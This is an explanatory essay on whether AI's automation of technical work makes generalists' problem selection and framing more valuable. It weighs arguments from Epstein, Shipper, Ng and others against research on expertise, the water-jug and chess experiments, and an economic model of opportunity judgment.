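# Whether AI that automates deep technical skills makes generalist problem framing more valuable

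## The claim, its premises and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of the technical work that people used to train for years to do, above all in software. Economists, engineers and business writers disagree about which human skills become more valuable as a result. One common view favors generalists, who have worked in several fields, functions or industries, with less depth in each. A café owner who keeps the books, hires the staff and writes the menu is a generalist. A specialist has concentrated on one narrow field, like an accountant who handles only inheritance tax. On this view, once a machine can carry out a task, the scarce work is problem selection and problem framing. Problem selection means deciding which problem is worth working on. Problem framing means deciding exactly what the problem is, including its limits and what would count as a solution. Proponents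 of this view think people with broad knowledge do both best.

If the view is right, a centuries-old trend toward specialization is about to reverse. Some 250 years ago Adam Smith argued that dividing work among specialists multiplies output. In his pin factory, workers who each took one step, such as cutting the wire, made far more pins than a craftsman who made whole pins alone. Soumaya Keynes (2026) gathered recent evidence supporting Smith in *هل ينهي الذكاء الاصطناعي قروناً من «التخصص»؟* ("Is AI ending centuries of specialization?"), a Financial Times column that Al Bayan carried in Arabic. In the two centuries after 1550, British watchmaking split into dozens of occupations, including watch gilder and watch-spring maker. Researchers also used an AI model to grade Swedish occupations from 1880 to 2019 on how far each grew out of the division of labor and how far each depended on a new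 technology. Strongly specialized jobs made up about 60 percent of employment between 1990 and 2019, and strongly technological ones about a third.

Keynes also reported a doubt from the economist Luis Garicano. If AI makes a complicated specialty easy to use, doing the job yourself may cost less than coordinating with an outside expert, and the division of labor could reverse for the first time in any technological revolution. There are early signs that people are crossing occupational lines. About 17 percent of the work-related messages in OpenAI's data concern tasks from an occupation other than the user's.

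### The case for generalists

The case for generalists predates today's AI. In *Range: Why Generalists Triumph in a Specialized World* (2019), the journalist David Epstein based it on a distinction between kind and wicked environments. He credited the distinction to the psychologist Robin Hogarth in an interview on American Express' *The Next Chapter*. In a kind environment, the rules are clear and stable, patterns recur, and feedback is quick and accurate. Hogarth's example, which *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) retells, is the weather forecaster. In a wicked environment, the rules are unclear or incomplete, and feedback is late, misleading, or both. A hiring manager, for example, sees how the people she chose turn out but never learns how the rejected ones would have done. Epstein argued that specialists flourish in kind environments and generalists in wicked ones, where ideas from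 elsewhere help.

That last step goes beyond Hogarth's framework. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, by Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, defines a wicked environment as one where the information people learn from doesn't match the setting in which they apply what they learned. This implies that experience can mislead people there, but Epstein needs separate evidence that broad experience misleads them less.

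Dan Shipper brought AI into the argument in *Why Generalists Own the Future*, an essay first published in September 2024 by Every, the media company he runs. He accepted that a language model (an AI system that works with text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) beats anyone's shallow knowledge, but argued that generalists stand out for their ability and desire to adapt to new situations. He reasoned that language models do well in kind environments, as experts do, and badly on entirely new problems. AI therefore threatens experts, while generalists can use it to learn an unfamiliar field quickly and to draw on knowledge from other fields. Shipper expects an "allocation economy", in which people earn their living by deploying intelligence well and the winner is whoever "knows which questions to ask in the first place."

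Part of Shipper's argument is out of date. He was writing about GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AI has since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so novelty alone no longer puts a problem beyond AI. A version of his distinction may still hold if it separates work with checkable answers from work without them.

In *AI Rewards Generalists Who Can Build New Skills*, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist behind the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that AI increases demand for work that complements coding. A complement is something that becomes more valuable when another thing becomes cheaper or better, as ink does when printers get cheap. As AI takes over coding, Ng observes, developers have more time for what senior engineers used to do, such as choosing a technical architecture and helping to decide what a product must do. He sees the same change starting in other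 work, such as recruiting. Some companies employ one person to find job candidates, another to handle scheduling and a third to run the hiring process, but Ng reports that single recruiters now do all of this with AI. He expects such broader roles to pay more.

Ng's generalist is less broad than Shipper's, though. The recruiter who runs the whole process is broad within recruiting but may know nothing about other fields. Ng also makes exceptions for careers in which people specialize as they become more senior, such as that of a doctor who masters a single condition, and he expects demand for human skill to grow in many of those too. Even the broad roles may be temporary. A letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reposted by The Code, predicts that the job of AI engineer will split into specialties as the field matures, as software engineering did.

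In *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, the economics blogger Noah Smith also predicts demand for generalists, but for a different reason. He argues that AI's strengths are uneven and keep shifting, so companies cannot tell which tasks to hire for. Smith thinks they will hire people who keep learning what AI does badly and fill the gaps, much as Japanese companies rotated their "salarymen" between personnel, accounting and product design. He concedes that this system may have contributed to Japan's low office productivity. The generalists he describes fill gaps and supervise, and problem framing is barely part of their work.

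### The case for specialists

The opposing camp draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. If AI provides basic competence in everything, it is a substitute for shallow breadth. A substitute, unlike a complement, reduces the value of what it replaces. Compact digital cameras, for example, lost value when phones began to take good photographs. The writer Nat Eliason, whom Shipper quotes and answers, called trying to be a generalist "the worst professional mistake you can make right now." Eliason predicted that within three to five years anyone will be able to rent a generalist's whole collection of skills for $30 a month.

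Sean Goedecke, a software engineer at GitHub, argues in *LLMs reward expertise*, an essay that O'Reilly republished in September 2026, that language models turn everybody into a generalist, so being one gives no advantage. He studied a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. Tao wrote short messages, said when a result looked more complicated than he had hoped, proposed other approaches, and almost never took the model's advice on what to try next. Goedecke says that he himself could not have got as far with unlimited use of the same model. Tao was deciding which approach to pursue and what a good answer would look like, which is close to what the other camp calls framing, and he could do it because he understood the mathematics.

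A second argument concerns verification, or checking whether work is correct and fit for its purpose. *Domain Expertise Has Always Been the Real Moat* (2026), an essay on software, compares two people using an AI coding agent. One is a logistics dispatcher who cannot program but sees at once that no driver could legally work the shift the agent has drawn up. The other is a strong engineer, new to medical billing, who can confirm that the program runs and passes its tests but cannot tell a correct billing rule from a plausible wrong one. Before AI, the engineer could slowly learn the trade and then build the system, while the dispatcher had no comparable way to build one. The agent now supplies the programming skill the dispatcher lacks, but it does not supply the engineer's missing knowledge of billing.

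The essay calls the engineer a generalist, which is doubtful by the definitions above because he has years of depth in one field. AI has made that depth less valuable, so the comparison is between two specialists. It is good evidence that some kinds of depth hold their value better than others, but weaker evidence against the value of the broadly experienced people Epstein and Shipper had in mind.

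In *Expertise in the age of AI*, a software manager describes a team lead who used Claude Code to nearly finish a feature in a few days, when it would normally take a senior developer about a month. He built only the part that runs on the server and left the user interface to "Matt's Claude", referring to the colleague who leads that side. The team lead thought it mattered who was directing the tool, even though both men had the same one.

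In *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?*, Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi (2026) agrees that framing and verification matter more as AI produces more of the work in between, but holds that both require deep knowledge of the field. *Expert Generalists*, which describes hiring and training at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, takes a middle position. It treats the ability to work across fields as a sophisticated expertise in its own right, which few people have but companies can train.

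Nearly all the evidence on both sides is practitioners reasoning from what they have seen, much of it in software. It is enough to make each position coherent, but deciding between them requires other evidence.

### Six premises

The case for generalists combines three claims: that problem framing becomes more valuable, that people will do it, and that generalists do it best. Jarrahi accepts the first two, at least for now, and rejects the third. The full argument can be broken down further into six premises, all of which it needs.

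1. AI does narrow expert work well and cheaply.
2. This raises the value of selecting and framing problems.
3. People, not AI, go on doing the framing.
4. Generalists frame better than specialists.
5. With AI supplying depth, generalists need little of their own.
6. Framing stays scarce enough to earn good pay.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If each were 80 percent likely and independent of the rest, the chance that all six are true would be only about 26 percent. They are not independent, however. The faster AI improves at expert work, the more likely premise 1 becomes and the less likely premise 3 becomes. Premises 4 and 5 are also easy to confuse. Epstein's case, if sound, supports premise 4, that breadth helps people see problems well. The examples of the dispatcher and the engineer bear on premise 5, because they suggest that someone without deep expertise cannot tell when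 the expertise they borrow is wrong.

The consequences also depend on which premise fails. If premise 3 is false, the value of framing goes to whoever owns the AI, or to nobody in particular. If premise 4 is false, framing may still become the best-paid human work, but specialists would collect the pay.

Premise 6 is separate from premise 2 because something can be useful without commanding a high price. Water is indispensable, but tap water costs almost nothing because it is plentiful. Cheap technical work may make good framing far more useful, but if millions of people freed from technical tasks can all do it tolerably well, competition will hold its price down. Ng's claim that demand for higher-level work is rising concerns premise 2, while his forecast of higher pay also depends on premise 6. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, David Autor and Thompson (2026) show that exposure to automation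 is a poor predictor of what happens to an occupation. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks did similar routine work forty years ago, but the two occupations fared differently after that, even though computers had seemed sure to make both obsolete. Autor and Thompson argue that the outcome depends on how a technology changes the value of the expertise that remains.

### How far AI has taken over expert technical work

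Premise 1 is the easiest to settle, at least for software and other work with checkable answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 publicly available models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

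Use inside companies supports the same conclusion. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in an October 2026 securities filing covered by Infobae that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

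The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much engineering it does. One reader who commented on Smith's essay objected that engineers define and solve problems and that coding is incidental to the job. Another, a software engineer, said that producing code was never the most important part of it. A time horizon of 27 hours also means that the model fails on half the tasks of that length, so somebody has to check which ones it got wrong.

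Human experts still lead where nobody can check success quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can confirm the answer, but is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction, where success is vague or takes years to show. Choosing a research direction is problem selection, so the gap supports premise 3 for now. It supports premise 4 less, because the METR staff who judged the designs are themselves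 specialists in testing AI.

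## What problem framing is and how far it depends on expertise

Suppose many patients leave a hospital's emergency department before seeing a doctor. Somebody first has to notice they are leaving, which may take a while if nobody counts them. A manager then selects this problem over others, such as staff turnover. The hospital next frames the problem by choosing an aim. It could try to shorten everyone's wait or only to make sure seriously ill patients stay, and the two aims call for different remedies. Staff then break the problem into parts, such as registration and the supply of beds, solve each part, and judge whether the result is good enough.

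The claim about generalists concerns selecting and framing problems. Some versions add noticing them, which the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call "opportunity judgment". Judging the answer is tied to framing, because part of framing a problem is saying what would count as a solution, and whoever judges the answer applies that standard. Someone who couldn't recognize a good answer would therefore have trouble framing the question.

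The idea that framing a problem matters more than solving it predates today's AI. In *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it, since the solution may be "merely a matter of mathematical or experimental skill." Today in Science History reproduces the passage. Generalists could cite it in their favor, but Einstein's own framings came out of physics. His 1905 paper on relativity opens with an oddity in the theory of electricity. When a magnet and a wire move past each other, the same current flows whichever of them is moving, yet the theory explained the two cases differently, which most people would not have thought to question.

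### Research on finding and structuring problems

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to observe framing as it happened by studying students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. The project began in 1963, according to *The Artists Project* (Freeman, 2009). *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, by Csikszentmihalyi's former doctoral student Keith Sawyer, describes the procedure. Each of 31 students had an hour to choose from 27 objects and draw a still life. About half picked their objects quickly, sketched an outline and spent the rest of the hour developing it. The others turned objects over, rearranged them, erased and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes. The researchers called this second approach "problem finding". Art critics judged the problem finders' drawings more original and more attractive.

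Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students and asked about gallery shows, sales and jobs. The problem finders had been far more successful. Of the 11 students who had done the least problem finding, eight had given up art. Other accounts differ. HKU's *Problem finding in art* reports that the researchers traced all 31 students, and edCircuit puts the first follow-up at seven years and a second one eleven years later. HKU also reports that a 1985 study by Moore found the same pattern among middle-school writers.

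The art study suggests that spending time on framing helps, but it is weak evidence about why. Students who cared more about art may have both explored for longer and stuck with the career. It also doesn't show whether generalists frame better, because all the students were training in the same field. The problem finders worked out what their drawings were about partly by drawing, which makes it harder to argue that people can keep the framing and hand over everything else. If other work resembles art in this respect, people who stop doing the technical part may lose some of their ability to frame it.

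Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a more exact account of what framing adds in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He listed the conditions that a "well structured" problem should meet, mainly a definite test for any proposed solution and a way to describe the starting point, the goal and every possible state in between. He thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that no problem is well structured until somebody has prepared it. He granted that much of the effort of problem solving goes into this preparation and only a fraction into solving the prepared problem, but he rejected the view that preparation is the only real work. He and Allen Newell had argued that if it were, a person given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem.

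Simon mainly wanted to show that AI could handle ill-structured problems without any new kind of mechanism. In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2016) reviewed forty years of later research and supported Simon's claim that the same principles apply to all problems, though they apply differently as problems become less structured.

His examples also show where the structure comes from. An architect starts with little more than an instruction to design a house, some facts about the family and a budget. Thinking about the house leads the architect to consider heating, and then to ask what temperature to maintain indoors, how cold the winters get and how much warmth the walls let out. The architect gets the answers from memory, handbooks or specialists, and each answer makes a vague part of the job definite. On this account, framing continues throughout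 the job and keeps drawing on technical knowledge.

Simon's other example gives more support to the case for generalists. He quoted Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 description of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, described in general terms the speed, range, guns and armor he wanted. The Director of Naval Construction turned these into outline schemes with sizes and costs. Specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and other areas then added their own requirements, until some fourteen departments were involved and round-table meetings were needed to settle the conflicts. Murray wrote that the Director and his officers needed "a good general knowledge" of all these subjects to draft schemes that the experts would accept. Framing the design problem therefore required breadth, but the people who had it were naval constructors by profession, and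 Murray thought they could maintain it only through close contact with the specialists.

### Physics problems that look different to experts

Simon's examples are illustrations, not tests. The best-known test comes from Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*. They typed 24 mechanics problems from a textbook onto cards and gave them to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The participants grouped the cards by how they would solve the problems, without using pencil or paper.

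Both groups made about the same number of piles, 8.4 on average for the doctoral students and 8.6 for the undergraduates. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with "blocks on inclined planes". The doctoral students grouped problems by the law of physics that would solve them, such as the conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates, perhaps because they had to work out the principle before sorting each problem.

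For a second study, Chi and her colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the governing laws varied separately, including two that differed only in the question at the end. A novice who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems entirely by appearance. He filed two under conservation of energy because their wording mentioned energy. The main principle in both was conservation of momentum, so anyone who frames them his way will start from the wrong law.

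The experts' advantage came from what they inferred from a problem's words, not from reading more carefully. When the researchers asked people to circle the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, experts and novices circled many of the same ones, and the experts circled fewer. But from a phrase about a falling block, for example, an expert would infer a condition that the text never stated, such as a "before and after" situation, that pointed to a law. When asked for their basic approach to each problem, two physicists named a principle almost every time, while two novices, both with A grades in the course, either spoke in generalities or started listing equations.

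These studies were small. Most of the experts were still students, and the detailed results of the second study come from single individuals. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with three whole classes and found that expertise varied much more among beginners than the 1981 experiment suggested. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre confirmed that experts rely mostly on principles and novices mostly on appearances. But they also found that superficial likeness clearly hurt the experts' performance, and that novices could use principles. Experts and novices therefore do differ, but less sharply than the usual retelling implies.

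The experiment also covers only part of framing. A textbook problem has a set goal and one right answer, so the students had to recognize what kind of problem it was but not decide whether the speed of the block was worth knowing.

### When practice hides a better solution

The classic evidence against experts comes from water-jug experiments that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives examples of the puzzles. In one, you must measure out exactly 100 units of water using jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. You fill the largest jug, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several puzzles that the same method solves, you get jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The old method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but you can also just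 fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3 units.

Over 80 percent of Luchins's participants kept to the long method even though a shorter one would have worked, according to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*. Luchins then set a puzzle that only the short method would solve, and 64 percent failed it, compared with 5 percent of a control group that had skipped the practice puzzles. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, later varied the amount of practice among 81 undergraduates.

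| Practice puzzles | Used the short method on both of the next two puzzles, where either method worked | Solved the puzzle that only the short method solves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single practice puzzle made most students miss or ignore the shortcut, but it took 20 or more to make many students fail a puzzle they would otherwise have solved. The six groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

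Sticking to the long method may be sensible because it takes only a few seconds, so looking for a shortcut would probably waste time, as Shulman (1951) pointed out in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*. That could explain why people didn't switch when both methods worked, but not why so many then failed the puzzle that needed the short one. The habit is also hard to break. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind," more than half found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). But Abraham and Edith Luchins wrote in 1950, in an abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, that their various attempts to prevent or weaken the habit had mostly failed.

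Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet pointed out, however, that solving forty puzzles does not make anyone an expert, so they studied chess, where real experts are easy to find. They set positions with two ways to win, one familiar and the other less familiar but better. The familiar one often kept even experts from finding the better one, and their performance fell to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. But the stronger the players were, the less the familiar solution misled them.

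A later experiment by the same group tracked the eyes of five expert players as they looked for the quickest checkmate. All five settled on a well-known five-move sequence and insisted that nothing faster existed, although a three-move mate was available. They said they were looking for a faster mate, but their gaze stayed on the squares that mattered for the one they knew. When the researchers moved one bishop to rule out the familiar mate, the players found the shorter one easily. Bilalić and McLeod report that some grandmasters saw the better solution while the familiar one was still available, but even they failed when the position was tricky enough.

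In chess, greater expertise protected players from their own habits. But chess is a kind environment, and experts may fare worse when the rules change. Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment in which Frensch and Sternberg altered the rules of bridge. The experts still played better than the novices, but deep changes to the game gave them more trouble than they gave the novices. Bilalić and colleagues answer that bridge with new rules is a different game, in which nobody was yet an expert. That is a fair defense of expertise within its own field, but specialists whose field AI is changing are in much the same position as the bridge players.

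None of these experiments included a generalist in the sense used here. They compared people with more and less experience of one activity, whereas someone who has worked in five fields brings habits from all five. The jug and chess experiments show that practice can narrow what a person sees, but not that breadth widens it.

### Which kinds of framing need depth

In a story that management teachers like to tell, the tenants of an office building complain that its elevator is slow. Engineers propose a faster motor or a second elevator, both expensive. Somebody else suggests hanging mirrors beside the doors, and the complaints stop because people have something to look at while they wait. The story is an anecdote with no measurements behind it, and the building and date vary between tellings, but it is a clear example of reframing. Whoever suggested the mirrors changed the goal from making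 the wait shorter to making it less boring.

The person who thought of the mirrors didn't need to know any engineering. Anyone who has waited for an elevator knows it is dull, and anyone can tell whether tenants have stopped complaining. But that person did need to know who was waiting and what they needed the elevator for. In a hospital where the same elevator takes patients to surgery, mirrors might stop the complaints without making the delay any less dangerous for those patients.

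A conjecture that the mathematicians Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra published in the 1980s is very different. An ordinary whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so 12 is always 2 × 2 × 3. This fails in some larger number systems. If you allow the square root of −5, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down any further. Number theorists use a system's class group, a finite collection of elements with a rule for combining them, to measure how badly unique factorization fails in that system.

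Before Cohen and Lenstra took up the question, mathematicians had computed long tables of class groups and found patterns they could not explain. For one common family of number systems, the size of the class group was divisible by 3 in about 43 percent of cases, when a naive guess would be a third. Certain types of group rarely appeared. Each number system has exactly one class group, so no chance is involved, but Cohen and Lenstra asked what kind of random draw would produce such a list. They proposed that a group should appear in inverse proportion to its number of symmetries, which are the ways to rearrange its elements without disturbing the rule for combining them. Of the two types of group with nine elements, one has 6 symmetries and the other has 48, so the first should appear eight times as often.

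This was very good framing because it turned an untidy table into precise predictions that others could try to prove. AI agents at Google DeepMind have proved one case, as Radar Digital reported in December 2026. Breadth may have helped, since treating a fixed list as if it were random is a habit from probability theory. But it is hard to see how anyone except a number theorist could have produced this framing. An outsider would not have known that 43 percent was surprising, could not have stated the question without the idea of a class group, and could not have told a good answer from a bad one.

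The two examples differ in the language people need to state the problem and recognize success. If everyday language is enough, technical depth adds little to the framing, and knowledge of the people affected adds more. Practice may even get in the way, as it did with the water jugs, if engineers who have always made elevators faster keep trying to make them faster. If the problem can only be stated in a field's technical terms, people without depth in that field will either miss it or, like the undergraduates in the physics experiment, mistake it for a different problem.

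Much paid work lies in between. It is easy to say in ordinary words that a medical billing system should get the hospital what it is owed. The constraints are in the billing rules, which the engineer compared earlier with a dispatcher didn't know well enough. Similarly, the battleship's goal could be stated in a few general terms, but its constraints came from fourteen departments. In such cases a generalist can propose the goal, but a person or system with deep knowledge has to supply the constraints, and the goal often changes once they are known. This counts against premise 5, that generalists need little depth of their own, unless AI can supply the constraints reliably and the generalist can tell when it has missed one.

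The elevator example also raises a problem for premise 6, that framing is scarce enough to earn good pay. Generalists can do this kind of framing because it takes no special knowledge, so nearly everyone else can too. If it pays well, it will be because few people think of trying it.

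## Why cheaper technical work can raise the value of finding problems

The mirrors beside the elevator were cheap to hang. Many other good ideas go unused because they would cost more to carry out than they are worth, so a person who keeps having them gains little. According to premise 2, AI changes this. If technical work becomes cheap, more ideas are worth acting on, so the ability to come up with them should be worth more.

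*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) turns this intuition into a mathematical model. The title comes from Steve Jobs, who called the computer a bicycle for the mind. The paper cites the passage by Einstein and Infeld and the research on art students as reasons to treat finding problems as a separate skill.

### A worker who keeps looking for improvements

A hypothetical designer is working on a new product. In each round, she looks for something to improve. With probability γ she finds something, works on it and gains M, the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort. She repeats this until she finds nothing to improve. γ measures her opportunity judgment, the ability to notice that something could be started or improved.

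Let V be what she can expect to gain from the whole job. With probability γ she finds an improvement, gains M, and is back where she started, with V still to come. So:

V = γ(M + V), which rearranges to V = γM / (1 − γ)

Suppose each improvement is worth 10. A designer with γ = 0.5 can expect 5 from the first round, 2.5 from the second (because she has only an even chance of reaching it), 1.25 from the third, and so on, for a total of 10. A designer with γ = 0.8 can expect 8, then 6.4, then 5.12, and so on, for a total of 40. The second designer is only 60 percent more likely to find an improvement in any round she reaches, but her expected total is four times as large because each find gives her another chance to look.

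Now give both designers software that doubles the gain from each improvement.

| Gain per improvement (M) | Output with γ = 0.5 | Output with γ = 0.8 | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 4 to 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 4 to 1 |

The better finder's lead doubles from 30 to 60, although she still produces exactly four times as much as her colleague.

Differentiating V with respect to γ gives the general rule, dV/dγ = M/(1 − γ)². Raising M also raises the benefit of a slightly higher γ, so the tool and opportunity judgment are complements. Because (1 − γ)² shrinks as γ rises, people who are already good at finding improvements gain most from getting better. With M at 10, raising γ by 0.01 adds about 0.4 to the output of the designer at 0.5 and about 2.6 to that of the designer at 0.8.

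This result follows almost directly from a single assumption, that a tool helps only after somebody has found a use for it. Where that is true, premise 2 holds for noticing opportunities. But the premise is about selecting and framing problems, and the model barely covers selection. In the model, every improvement is worth the same amount, so the designer never has to decide which of two is the better use of her time.

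### Implementation skill and payoff judgment

The same tool makes implementation skill, the ability to carry out a task once someone has defined it, less valuable. In the model, a tool raises the chance of success or makes trying easier, but it also reduces the benefit of each extra bit of human effort. The designer therefore puts less work into each improvement. She is still better off than she would be without the tool, because she would have gained even by working as hard as before.

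The less skilled people are at the work, the more they gain from the tool. In the version of the model that Agrawal and colleagues solve in full, the tool adds θ/s to the gain from each improvement, where θ is the quality of the tool and s is the worker's skill. A worker with half the skill gets twice the benefit, because she would have needed twice the effort to do what the tool now does.

Payoff judgment is the ability to know which action to take in a given situation. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an early draft by the three economists, used "judgment" in roughly this sense. It treated AI as a technology for prediction and judgment as figuring out what each outcome would be worth. Their example in the newer paper is a doctor who must diagnose a patient and then know of a treatment.

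Suppose the right treatment has a value of 100, a wrong one has a value of −50, and an AI tool raises the accuracy of diagnosis from 70 to 90 percent. The expected value of treating a patient then rises from 55 to 85. A doctor who can identify a treatment in nine cases out of ten gains an average of 27 per patient from the tool, while one who can do so in three out of ten gains only 9. Payoff judgment complements the tool here because a better diagnosis is useless to a doctor who cannot act on it.

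Complementarity fails if people respond to the tool by reducing their effort too much. Accuracy always rises in the medical example, but the authors show that it need not rise in general. A lawyer with a drafting tool might check her work so much less that fewer of her drafts turn out well, and still prefer the tool because it saves her time. A lawyer who knows exactly how to use a good draft loses more from having fewer of them than one who doesn't, so the tool is worth less to her. In the version with θ/s, the two effects cancel out, and payoff judgment doesn't affect how much a worker gains from the tool.

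This weakens the support for premise 2. In the general model, payoff judgment includes recognizing whether a piece of writing serves its purpose, which resembles the part of framing that sets the standard for a solution. The case is therefore stronger for noticing opportunities than for judging results.

Few studies measure these abilities separately. The closest one Agrawal and colleagues found is a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The tool helped weaker debaters make clearer arguments, while it improved stronger debaters' credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as implementation and the other three as judgment. That is plausible, but rhetoric could just as easily count as implementation.

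### Why inequality may fall before it rises

A tool's effect on inequality can change direction as the tool improves, because it replaces one ability and amplifies another. For example, suppose one designer is better than another both at finding improvements (γ = 0.8 against 0.5) and at carrying them out. The gains per improvement below are invented, and the outputs are calculated with the formula for V.

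| Tool | Stronger designer: gain per improvement | Stronger designer: output | Weaker designer: gain per improvement | Weaker designer: output | Gap in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 38 |
| Basic | 11 | 44 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| Excellent | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The basic tool makes up for the weaker designer's lack of skill, which narrows the gap between the two designers. They then carry out improvements equally well and differ only in how many they find, so any further advance in the tool widens the gap. The ratio, however, falls from 20:1 to 4:1 and then stays there. Agrawal and colleagues likewise find that relative inequality can keep falling after the absolute gap has begun to grow.

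In their version, the abilities are unrelated to one another across a large workforce. As tools improve, inequality falls at first only if people differ enough in implementation skill relative to their differences in opportunity judgment. If everyone is equally skilled at implementation, better tools widen the gap from the start. The paper suggests that computers raised inequality because differences in judgment were large, whereas AI has so far mostly narrowed differences between workers because it is still in the first phase.

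They call this "wage inequality", but the link to wages is weak. In the equations behind the result, a better tool never makes an improvement more likely to succeed, because workers cut their effort until the odds are the same as before. Workers get the entire gain as saved effort, which employers have no obvious reason to pay for.

There is decent evidence for the first phase. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three field experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen software developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those using it completed about 26 percent more tasks (with a standard error of 10 percentage points). Less experienced developers gained more.

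The evidence for the second phase is thinner. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article, summarizes a study of Cursor, a programming tool that added an AI agent in November 2024. Less experienced people had been more likely to accept Cursor's autocomplete suggestions, but the pattern reversed with the agent. Each additional 6.6 years of experience went with a 6 percent higher rate of accepting the agent's code, and experienced developers were somewhat more likely to plan before asking for code. This fits the model if experience brings judgment, though accepting more code does not necessarily mean producing more of value.

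Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a different pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study covers AI tools from early autocomplete to agents that work alone, and less active developers gained more. This is a reason to doubt that the second phase has arrived, although less active developers aren't necessarily less skilled. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, describe the evidence on AI's effects as mixed.

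Using a different model, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) found in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* that productivity suffers most when too few people do an essential task, while wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. As tools improve, productivity and inequality can therefore rise together at one stage and diverge at another, so there may not be two distinct phases.

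### Full automation

Agrawal and colleagues also ask when a company would do better to remove the person using the tool. They assume that the makers of an automated system must fix its judgment in advance, so it spots at most as many opportunities as a human would.

Small shortfalls then compound over the rounds. If a machine is 90 percent as likely as the better designer to find an improvement in each round, its γ is 0.72 and hers is 0.8. By the formula, it makes about 2.6 improvements on average and she makes 4, so it makes 36 percent fewer. To match her, it would have to gain 56 percent more from each improvement, through better or cheaper work.

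The authors conclude from this that progress in AI could make full automation less attractive. Better tools let a person produce more, so a machine working alone has to perform better to be worth using instead. As support, they note that employment in retail banking rose after the cash machine was introduced, and that AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching completely.

The conclusion depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that the automated system stays the same while the tool improves, although the same advances in AI would probably improve both. The other is that a machine's judgment never exceeds a person's. If the machine were 10 percent better than the designer at finding improvements, its γ would be 0.88. The compounding that protected her would then favor the machine, which would make about 7.3 improvements, 83 percent more than she does.

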